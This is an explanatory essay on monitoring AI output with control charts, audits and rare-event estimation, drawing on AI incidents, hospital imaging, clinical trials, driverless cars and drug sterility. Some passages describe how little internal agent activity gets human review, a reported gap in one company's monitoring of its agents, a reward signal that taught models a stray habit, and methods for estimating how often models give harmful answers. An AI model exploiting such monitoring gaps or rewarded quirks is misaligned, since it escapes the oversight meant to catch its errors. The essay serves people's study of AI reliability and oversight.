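Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the Claude Code system prompt. It will more gradually release changes that might reduce the agent's abilities, and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. The last measure matters because the 2026 faults arose in the software around the model, so checks on the model alone would not have covered them. Anthropic's direct service to developers, which does not use that software, was unaffected.

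### Two mistaken responses

An investigation on this scale makes sense when there is good evidence that something has changed, but not after every defect. If someone adds a line to the assistant's instructions for each of the four defects in a normal day's sample, the instructions will grow by about 120 lines in a month. Any of these lines could worsen replies that used to be good, as Anthropic's length limit worsened some code, and the chart will have no stable baseline because the instructions keep changing.

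The habit is hard to break because it seems to work. After an unlucky day with nine defects, the next day will probably have about four no matter what anyone does, and people will credit the newest instruction for the drop.

Deming warned that such tampering makes variation worse. Suppose the company wants replies to average 120 words, and the daily average varies around this by chance. On Monday the replies average 128 words, so the manager lowers the target to 112 for Tuesday, even though 120 was already right. If the manager corrects every miss like this, each day's average will miss 120 by that day's random error minus the previous day's. This doubles the variance and increases the typical miss by about 41%.

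The company should still correct the individual customer's refund. It should also fix any obvious mistake in the process that a defect reveals, such as a wrong phone number in the instructions, without waiting for an alarm.

Other managers treat each error as a separate accident, even when the error rate is built into the process. They apologise for each bad reply, remind staff to be careful, and get another 200 defects the next day. They will see no signal on the chart that they need to do more, because its centre line is already 2%.

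To lower that rate, the company would collect defects over a longer period and look for common types. In 20 days of audit samples, it would find about 80 defects, about 36 of them in refund replies, although refunds make up only 15% of the traffic. If ordinary software calculated the refund amounts and prevented two thirds of those refund defects, the company would have 60 fewer defects a day and the overall rate would fall to 1.4%.

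It can be hard to know at first whether complaints have one cause. After complaints increased in autumn 2025, OpenAI's Codex team assigned a group of engineers to work only on investigating them for a week. They checked whether user retention varied with the agent's software version, server cluster, hardware and other factors. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on and off, to leave fewer possible causes.

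Tibo reports that the team found several small faults and changes in how people used the agent, but no large fault that would explain a consistent decline. The team removed the older hardware, improved compaction and advised users to keep conversations short. The investigation was worthwhile, but a manager who insisted on a single cause would have kept the engineers searching or blamed the wrong change.

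### When the model has no readable cause

Engineers can sometimes trace a software fault to a particular line of code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights, which often contain no readable instruction that explains an error. Investigators may still be able to find the cause in the model's training.

OpenAI did this with a habit that became noticeable in late 2025, when its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The company was not especially alarmed until the habit became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

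Splitting the traffic by personality gave the first good clue. Responses to users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality were only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as all other responses. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

The researchers then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, the words became more common at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the pattern had probably spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Later training on the model's own outputs could reinforce it.

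OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause, and the new model had the same problem. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress it, which limits the symptom in that product but does not change the model's weights.

This investigation depended on access to reward signals, training data and responses produced during training. A company that rents the model has none of these. It can switch to another version, change the instructions or documents, or add a check, and then measure whether the defect rate falls. Returning to an earlier version is often the safest option because the company has already measured its error rate, but the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

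Any new instruction can have side effects. If the company tells the assistant never to promise a refund without checking the order, the assistant may make fewer wrong promises but start refusing refunds that customers are owed, or leave out steps in replies about deliveries. A test on refund requests alone would miss the delivery problem. The company would need about 2,300 delivery replies under each version of the instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in delivery errors from 1% to 2% with an ordinary significance test. At five minutes each, grading them would take two people nearly five weeks. The company would probably have an AI model grade most of them, and use the new instructions with a small share of customers first.

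## Has process monitoring caught failures that output review missed?

In a few documented cases, process monitoring has caught failures that output review missed, mostly when an AI tool had stopped running or its inputs had changed. The best examples come from hospitals. They don't show that process control catches more failures overall than item-by-item approval, because no published trial appears to have compared the two on the same AI output.

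### What a fair comparison would need

A fair trial on the customer replies would randomly split incoming requests between two identical copies of the pipeline. One group of staff would approve or reject drafts from the first copy. The other group would spend the same number of hours grading samples from the second copy and fixing the causes of errors. The copies must be separate because any correction to a shared pipeline would improve both groups' replies.

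The researchers would plant a known number of defects so that they could calculate an exact detection rate. They would also count natural defects, since planted ones may be easier to spot than the assistant's real errors. The trial would need planted process faults too, such as an old policy page left in the search index, because no chart responds to a single bad draft. At the end, graders who didn't know which group had handled each reply would count the escapes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a suitable log for outputs of AI research work. The log would record whether a person reviewed the output, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether anyone found them during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use.

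Equal staff hours matter because they leave the approvers time to read only a tenth of the drafts. Suppose each group handles 10,000 replies a day with 17 hours of staff time, enough to grade 200 replies carefully or read 1,000 drafts at a minute each. If the approvers are as good as See's factory inspectors, they stop 17 of the 200 daily defects. The graders stop none, because they audit replies after sending. Over 60 uneventful days, about 11,000 defects get through under approval and 12,000 under process control.

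Suppose a fault doubles the defect rate from day 21. If the approvers only accept and reject drafts, about 18,300 defects escape by day 60. If the graders notice the fault and remove it within a week, about 13,400 escape.

With 167 hours a day, the approvers could read every draft, and only 30 defects a day would escape. Process control could match that only by cutting the normal defect rate from 2% to 0.3%. But if the approvers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 173 defects would escape each day. Having ordinary software calculate the refunds would do better, leaving about 140. A trial could favour either method depending on the hours allowed, the reviewers' skill, and whether anything broke during the trial.

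Monitoring has had few tests in live use, even counting those that don't compare it with another method. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of the 78 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. Most of the 45 were outside the academic literature, and many of those were vendors' websites. Some vendors state how many teams use their product, but this doesn't show whether the product catches failures.

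### Two comparisons from clinical trials

The nearest thing to a fair comparison comes from clinical trials rather than AI. Trial organisers send monitors to hospitals to check the trial records, and for years many monitors compared every entry with the patient's original notes. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tested whether monitors could check less.

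The study randomly assigned 213 sites from 11 trials to full checking or a lighter scheme based on risk. Under the lighter scheme, monitors still confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but they checked other key data for only a sample of patients. In intermediate-risk trials, the sample was at least 20% of a site's patients, or at least 50% if the site had noticeable problems. The study randomised whole sites because monitors retrain local staff when they find a problem, which affects all of a site's patients. Independent auditors, who didn't know which scheme a site had used, then looked for remaining serious faults.

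The two schemes left almost the same share of patients with a serious fault. At the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, full checking would have reduced that share by only 8.2%, although its monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site. This is good evidence that checking a sample can be enough to find systematic problems in how people run a procedure.

But the auditors found serious faults in 996 of 1,618 patients, or 62%, so the lighter scheme matched a poor standard. The researchers suspected that overcomplicated trial rules caused many of the faults, which neither kind of checking could fix. They also excluded high-risk trials. Monitors can often correct a trial record weeks later, but a company can't take back a wrong reply that a customer has already acted on.

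A second study, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), tested whether central data could direct monitors to the worst sites. It paired 42 sites that had set off warning signs, such as late forms or many missing answers, with similar sites that had set off few or none. Visits found at least one new serious fault at 88% of the first group and 81% of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The warnings did somewhat better when the researchers left out failures to renew patients' consent, many of which concerned minor changes to the listed side effects. Visits then found serious faults at 86% of the sites with warnings and 60% of those with few or none.

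Warning signs of this kind are indirect measures, like customer complaints or the length of a reply, so a chart of them can show no problem while the work is bad. Later evidence is more encouraging about central data in general. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, says that central statistical monitoring has improved several indicators of data quality.

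### Charts on artificial shifts

Researchers who put control charts on AI systems often create the change they want to detect, so that they know when it happened. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) did this with medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Their method measures how much each image differs from the expected images and charts that measure over time. It doesn't need a diagnosis to compare with the AI's answer, so it can run on every image.

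According to the journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, the chart responded instantly when other kinds of X-ray replaced chest X-rays. It took less than a day to detect a change from adults' chest X-rays to children's, and a few days to detect CT scans taken at the wrong angle. False alarms were rare. The method caught 85% of individual X-rays of children, compared with 98% of the other unsuitable images, but the chart still detected a run of them quickly.

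These are large, abrupt changes, and a radiologist would notice most of them at a glance. The results are most relevant where nobody looks at the images before the AI's answer takes effect.

A factory experiment by Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, measured whether acting on the alarms helped. Mascha took an AI model that inspects photographs of laser welds, then shifted and rotated the images to simulate a camera slowly slipping out of position. With no correction, the model's accuracy, averaged over good and defective welds, was 64%. Four repairs on a fixed schedule raised it to 85%, while four triggered by a control chart raised it to 96%. Repairing the camera after every batch took 147 repairs and did hardly any better than the control chart.

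The chart clearly outperformed a timetable with the same number of repairs. The test was easy in one respect, since each simulated repair removed the fault completely. A company that gets an alarm about its customer replies still has to find out what to repair.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

In spring 2020, hospitals suddenly began seeing COVID-19 patients, while patients with other conditions stayed away. This was a real shift with a known date, and two groups later ran monitoring on their hospitals' X-rays from that period to see how it would have responded.

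In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) used 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital. Their method combines the appearance of the images, the information stored with them (such as the patient's position) and the AI model's outputs. It gives a single score for how much the latest 30 days differ from a reference period in late 2019.

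The score crossed its alarm threshold about 27 days after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020, with no false alarms beforehand. Much of the delay came from the 30-day window, which at first contained mostly images from before the pandemic. A shorter window would reduce the delay but make the score noisier.

The pandemic was obvious to the hospital without a chart, but its effect on the model was much less obvious. The model became worse at detecting an enlarged heart and stayed worse. Over the same period, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks bigger in those images, so they are less useful for judging its size. Meanwhile, the model became better at detecting lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung.

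A high score therefore meant that the model's performance had become unpredictable, though not necessarily worse. For an enlarged heart, performance was within its normal range in 71% of the periods when the score was below the threshold, but in only 5% of those when it was above. For fluid in the lungs, the share was almost the same with or without an alarm. Merkow and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to audit the model, which seems right, since the hospital could not have learned from the score alone which diagnoses to distrust.

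Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. They tracked a model's AUROC, averaged over 14 conditions. AUROC measures how well a model ranks images with a condition above images without it. The average barely moved during the first wave of COVID-19, but a test that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected a change after a delay.

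A change in the patients isn't itself a failure of the model, so this case doesn't show that performance monitoring missed one. If the model was still equally accurate, the flat line was correct and the alarm was a reason to check. The better argument against relying on the average is that it can hide changes in performance on individual conditions. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, scores for single conditions moved more than the averages did. Those scores were also much noisier, so watching all of them would bring more false alarms.

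The test for changed inputs also missed some shifts. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. With 500 images, it missed even large increases in the share of men. A small hospital might take months to collect enough images for the 4,000-image test.

In both studies, the "correct" diagnoses came from software that read radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have looked like a change in the model. Both studies show that charting a model's inputs can reveal a real change without anyone grading its outputs. Neither measured how soon radiologists using the AI would have noticed its mistakes, so a careful reader might have caught the problem faster.

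### Monitoring in working hospitals

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful account of monitoring in daily use. It describes 17 AI tools for radiology built by staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Together, the tools run more than 10,000 times a week. People review their outputs, and since spring 2024 the team has also monitored the tools with weekly counts, control charts and annual reviews.

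The weekly count for two of the tools fell to zero. One maps nerve fibres in brain scans. It stopped because someone had changed the description that scanners attach to the images, so the routing software no longer recognised them. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change in the hospital's computer systems had cut it off. The team spotted both problems from a weekly email and the control charts.

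This is the clearest case of monitoring catching something that output review would miss, because there was no output to review. A reviewer with an empty queue may assume there is nothing to do. But radiologists had often reported missing results themselves before the new monitoring began, so its main benefit may have been speed. The statistical method also hardly mattered, because anyone who counted the runs would have seen that there were none.

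A control chart also revealed a reviewer's mistake. The number of times staff accepted or rejected results from a body composition tool rose far above its normal limit. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone tool had been responding to both tools' results. This mattered because accepting a result allows it into the patient's record. The team explained the mistake to the user and improved its training materials.

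In another case, people noticed the failures but couldn't explain them until someone pooled the data. A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing on some scans. Each time, a specialist had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised the typical turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. Staff reported the crashes individually, and each one looked different. The annual review compared failed and successful scans and traced the failures to unusually large images and thin slices, which a new type of scanner often produced. The team stopped sending those scans to the tool and developed a new model for them.

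That tool's monthly failure rate had been climbing through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5% because older, successful scans kept it low. A manager who looked only at the average would have seen nothing alarming.

The Mayo team still relies on people to find outputs that are wrong but complete, such as an outline around the wrong area. Its automatic alerts cover crashes, missing runs and unusual inputs, so the successes are weak evidence of how well a chart would detect wrong refund amounts in customer replies. Cook and colleagues give no count of failures that both the charts and the reviewers missed.

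Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial AI products. For one trust, they used cumulative sum charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to track how often each product reported each finding. Most charts gave no signal, but four did. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and there were many charts, so some or all of the four signals could be due to chance. Nobody checked whether the products' answers had become less accurate.

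Other charts tracked how often human readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected its results over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one trust but rose at the other, from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session, according to the fitted model. The rise could reflect growing automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the AI was reliable. The study didn't compare their decisions with correct diagnoses, so the data can't show which explanation is right. No individual reader crossed a control limit.

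Some of the authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. They acknowledge that the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and that the second trust's data expired before anyone extracted it, so they could not chart the products' findings there.

### A good average and a repeated fault in driverless cars

Nobody approves each turn or lane change that a driverless car makes. Its safety depends on how well the developer builds and tests the system, monitors it on the road and corrects its faults. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. That month, Fortune reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

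That large difference, over a very long distance, is strong evidence that a system can be safer than people without anyone approving each decision. It doesn't show how much monitoring contributed, since the cars might simply drive well. The analysis also didn't compare them with Waymo cars that had a human supervisor on board.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

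Waymo's earlier recalls, which were software updates, show how specific such faults can be. The first, in February 2024, came after two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, a few minutes apart, while it was being towed backwards. The software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases there, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them.

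Such faults can persist alongside an excellent average because they have little effect on it. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in an injury-crash rate however often they happened. Even a fault that injures people may barely change the rate. If human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars had 18, one more Waymo crash would change the reduction from 82% to 81%. Yet every car running the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation.

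In office work, too, a good overall figure can hide failures on one kind of task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four AI models on tasks for regulated firms and found that one was 93% accurate across all the tasks but only 32% accurate at reconciling financial statements. The customer-reply assistant could likewise keep its overall defect rate at 2% while misinforming every customer who asked about returning a gift. Charting important situations separately helps only if the company chooses the right situations before it knows which will go wrong.

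In Austin, the school district documented the fault with cameras on its buses. On the freeway, the highway patrol was at the scene. These cases probably understate how often internal monitoring works, because a fault that a developer finds and fixes early rarely makes the news. They also show that it helps to have people outside the company who can see a failure and know whom to tell, but many AI errors have no such witness. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that hospitals can't depend on incident reports to find an AI's mistakes, because staff typically report so few problems with medical devices.

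### How much people still check

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems that were in use or on trial. For 74% of them, human judgement was the main way of evaluating the agent's work. A team that reads only a few examples each week could give the same answer, so this figure doesn't show that a person approved every output. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which is a closer sign of approval.

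Three quarters of the surveyed teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with users. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own events and networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of each practice's prevalence. The survey is also more than a year old, and agents now do much longer tasks.

The leading AI companies have moved much further from human review in their own research. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions run by its internal coding agents go to further review. People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts each week, or one for every 2,000 flags, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flagged material.

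The companies publish these figures voluntarily and define them differently, so readers can't compare them precisely. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions the monitors miss. Measuring that would require a random sample that includes unflagged transcripts.

That sample must also include activity that the monitors never receive. The evaluation group METR reported that an outside test in 2026 found gaps in one AI company's monitoring of its internal agents. Activity in such a gap produces no flags, so a chart of weekly flags would look normal whatever the agents did there.

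## Why do rare failures escape a statistical sample?

The charts described so far track errors that affect a few percent of replies, but some failures are much rarer and much worse. Suppose the company's assistant tells a customer about once a day that a recalled heater is safe to use. One such reply among 10,000 makes no visible difference to a 2% defect rate, and the day's audit sample of 200 will usually not include it.

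### What a clean sample proves

If a proportion p of replies are dangerous, the chance that a random sample of n replies contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the company needs a sample so large that a rate of p would leave it clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends the "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After n operations without one, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 such operations, the surgeon can therefore conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

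One day's clean sample of 200 therefore shows only that fewer than 1.5% of replies are dangerous. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean audits, or 150 days. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million, or about 41 years. Even perfect graders reading all 10,000 replies every day would need 300 days to show that.

In practice it takes longer. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, well under the first target, the company would have only a 22% chance of finding no dangerous replies in 150 days of samples. If the grader misses a fifth of dangerous replies, the 150 days become 188. The calculation also holds only if the AI pipeline stays the same throughout, so a new model from the supplier could make the earlier audits irrelevant.

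If auditors check 2% of replies and find no dangerous ones, there could still be up to about 150 dangerous replies (3 ÷ 0.02) in the full set. This limit is the same whether the audit covers a day or a year, so a longer clean record lowers the possible rate of failure but not the possible number of people harmed.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, but people sometimes misuse it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the clean record with what people already know about the risk. That is sensible for a familiar operation but helps less with a new AI model, because the company doesn't know how far its experience with the old one applies.

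### One dangerous reply among 10,000

The next table compares the arrangements on the heater reply. The 13.6% is the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, and the 89% is the automated check's rate in the same experiment. The 85% comes from See's factory inspectors.

| Arrangement | Chance of stopping the reply | Dangerous replies sent in a year, at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 200, after sending | 0% (2% chance of drawing it later) | 365 |
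| Approval of every draft, 13.6% detection | 13.6% | 315 |
| Approval of every draft, 85% detection | 85% | 55 |
| Automated check of every draft, 89% detection | 89% | 40 |

Even the poor reviewers stop more of these replies than the audit does, because they see every draft. They also find the cause sooner if they report what they catch. On average, the audit takes 50 days to sample one of these replies, and by then about 50 customers have received one. The poor reviewers would catch their first in about a week, and the automated check would catch its first in a day or so.

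Approving each draft takes far more time than the audit. In the audit's 17 hours, the poorly performing reviewers could read only a tenth of the drafts and would stop the dangerous reply 1.4% of the time. The automated check's figure also comes from obviously dangerous commands, and a polite, fluent letter about the wrong heater may be harder to catch.

When the company finds a wrong refund in the audit, it can pay the customer the difference, but it can't undo a house fire caused by a bad reply. When harm is irreversible, auditing replies after they are sent protects only later customers. To protect the first customer, the company has to stop the reply before it goes out or prevent the assistant from producing it.

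### Getting more information from few failures

When failures are this rare, the daily count is nearly always zero. A *time-between-events chart* plots the gap between one failure and the next, and signals an alarm when the gaps become unusually short. If the system gives one dangerous reply a day, the audit finds one about every 50 days. If the company investigates whenever the audit finds two within five days, it will have a false alarm roughly every 17 months. If the rate of dangerous replies rises tenfold, the alarm will come after about 13 days on average.

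That is a good result for so little data, but about 130 dangerous replies go out in those 13 days. At a normal failure rate of 1 in a million, the audit would find, on average, one failure in almost 14 years, so the chart would have no gaps between failures to plot. The company would have to rely on customers' reports, which are incomplete.

Near misses are more common than failures, so the company can measure them sooner. Suppose the assistant answers 50 product questions a day without opening the recall list, and one in 50 of those answers is dangerous. Ordinary software can count the skipped lookups in the logs of all 10,000 replies. A jump from 50 to 100 would be obvious the same day, long before the audit could show that dangerous replies had doubled. But this works only for dangers caused by skipped lookups. If someone leaves the heater off the recall list, the assistant can open the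 list every time and still give the wrong answer.

The company can also audit risky replies more heavily. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 replies concern product safety, and nine in ten dangerous replies are among them. If the company spends half its 200 audits on those 500, its chance of drawing the day's dangerous reply rises from 2% to 18%. The chance of drawing one on any other subject falls from 2% to about 1%, so this approach does worse than a uniform sample if the company has misjudged where the danger is. The overall estimate also becomes less stable, because each audited reply outside the safety group now represents 95 replies.

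Stress tests offer a much larger gain. If the company sends the assistant 3,000 realistic questions about recalled products and gets no dangerous answers, the rule of three puts the failure rate on such questions below 1 in 1,000. If only one customer in 1,000 asks such a question, dangerous answers to these questions make up less than 1 in a million of all replies. Two people could grade the 3,000 answers in about three weeks, instead of auditing ordinary traffic for 41 years.

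The result depends on how closely the test questions resemble real ones, and it covers only the failure the company thought of. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a deliberate search for the worst input can find failures too rare ever to happen in use, and it can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Finding a failure this way shows that it is possible, but the company still has to work out how often customers would encounter it.

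### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that got a safe answer once may get a dangerous one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

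An AI judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and with 10,000 tries per request, even rare errors by the judge affect the results. If it wrongly marked an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, those errors alone would put 63% of the requests in the harmful group. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called *importance sampling*:

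1. Make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often.
2. Collect answers from the copy and pick out the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by how likely the real model was to write it, compared with the copy.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers collected.

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the real model was a thousand times less likely to produce each one. Each counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer, so the real model's estimated rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a plain sample of 500 answers would usually contain no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get matching results.

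The estimated risk also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A test of one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer the next customer, who will phrase the question differently.

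*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rarer events by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model until it produces the event often. The researchers tested more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computing used to train the copy. On the smaller of the two models tested, estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of runs, which is precise enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion. But the larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the events in this family were the presence of particular tokens, which is much easier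 to define than a dangerous answer.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers instead of making an altered copy. They duplicate the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the answers' statistical weights to compensate. In a test on a tiny story-writing model, where about 1 story in 80,000 turned toxic, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version guided only by how toxic the unfinished story already looked was less efficient than plain sampling.

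The method's more useful advantage is that its samples can be reused when the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of "toxic" so that nearly seven times as many stories qualified, two rival methods that reused their old samples gave estimates about 60% too low. Estimates from three of the four versions of the new method were off by no more than about 2%. A company that revises its written standard after an incident would also need samples it can reuse.

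These three methods estimate failures for one fixed input at a time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies failures that depend on which input arrives, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It removes the randomness from the model's choices. In a deployed assistant, both the inputs and the model's choices vary.

To forecast failures across many requests, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Like a near miss, a request can have a worrying probability even if the model's one actual answer was harmless. They found that the highest probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set.

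Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, such forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The test requests and the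 later requests also came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask.

The company in the example rents its model, so it can't make an unsafe copy or adjust the weights. It could still use the forecasting method by replaying 1,000 saved requests 100 times each and having an AI model grade the results. That would test the whole pipeline, including the retrieved documents and tools, which none of these experiments did. It would also be subject to all the grading errors described earlier, and at these rates even a few false flags would outnumber the real failures.

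### How drug makers assure one in a million

Drug manufacturers face the same statistical problem with injections, which have to be free of live microbes. In the traditional sterility test, they try to grow microbes from a small number of finished units from a batch. If 1% of the units are contaminated, a 20-unit test passes the batch 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If 0.1% are contaminated, the test detects the contamination only 2% of the time, according to a table from the testing company Nelson Labs, and doubling the sample to 40 raises that to 3.9%.

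Testing every unit for sterility would destroy the whole batch. Even then, the result would be uncertain, because some microbes don't grow under the test's conditions (*Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing*, BioPharm International, 2022). *Parametric Release of Moist Heat Sterilized Products* (Sadowski and Langille, 2022) uses a case involving irradiated anthrax spores to illustrate the risk of relying too heavily on such tests.

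Since 1985 the FDA has allowed manufacturers to skip the sterility test for some products they sterilise with moist heat after sealing the container. Instead, they release each batch based on the steriliser's records, such as temperature and time, a practice called *parametric release*. The FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010) argues that these records can give more assurance than the test, which typically detects only major errors.

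The records are informative because microbes die at a measurable rate. At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of the survivors each minute. If a microbe's numbers fall tenfold every minute at 121 °C and each container starts with ten, an average of one per container is left after one minute. After two minutes, about one container in ten still has a live microbe, and after seven minutes about one in a million does. By the same arithmetic, *1222 Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*, a chapter of the US book of drug standards, requires at least seven tenfold reductions for a starting load of ten microbes.

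The standard calculation also assumes that microbes die ten times more slowly for every 10 °C drop in temperature. If a fault holds the steriliser at 117 °C during a 12-minute cycle meant for 121 °C, the cycle has the effect of only 4.8 minutes at 121 °C, and about one container in 6,000 stays contaminated. A 20-unit test would miss the contamination more than 99% of the time, but a working thermometer would show the low temperature immediately.

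Manufacturers can check the law without testing millions of containers. They put test strips carrying about a million heat-resistant spores into the steriliser, so a single strip shows what the heat does to a million spores. They also run shortened cycles that leave some spores alive, measure how fast the spores die, and use that rate to calculate what a full cycle will do. AI stress tests and importance sampling similarly make the failure common enough to count and then convert the result to normal conditions, but for AI the conversion is the weak point.

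Regulators attach strict conditions to parametric release. PIC/S's *Guidance on Parametric Release* (2001), written for drug inspectors, requires large safety margins and at least yearly revalidation. Under the guidance, a completely new product is unlikely to qualify, because the manufacturer first needs a history of satisfactory sterility tests. If the process records fail, the manufacturer cannot release the batch on the basis of a passed sterility test. The EU has also stopped accepting end-product tests as the only proof of sterility for veterinary medicines, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025).

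PIC/S also records the opposing view that the sterility test is the last chance to catch a failure. Staff who handled the product during the test sometimes noticed faults, such as damaged containers, that other tests had missed, so PIC/S wants manufacturers to replace that benefit with another check.

### Does an AI model have a comparable law?

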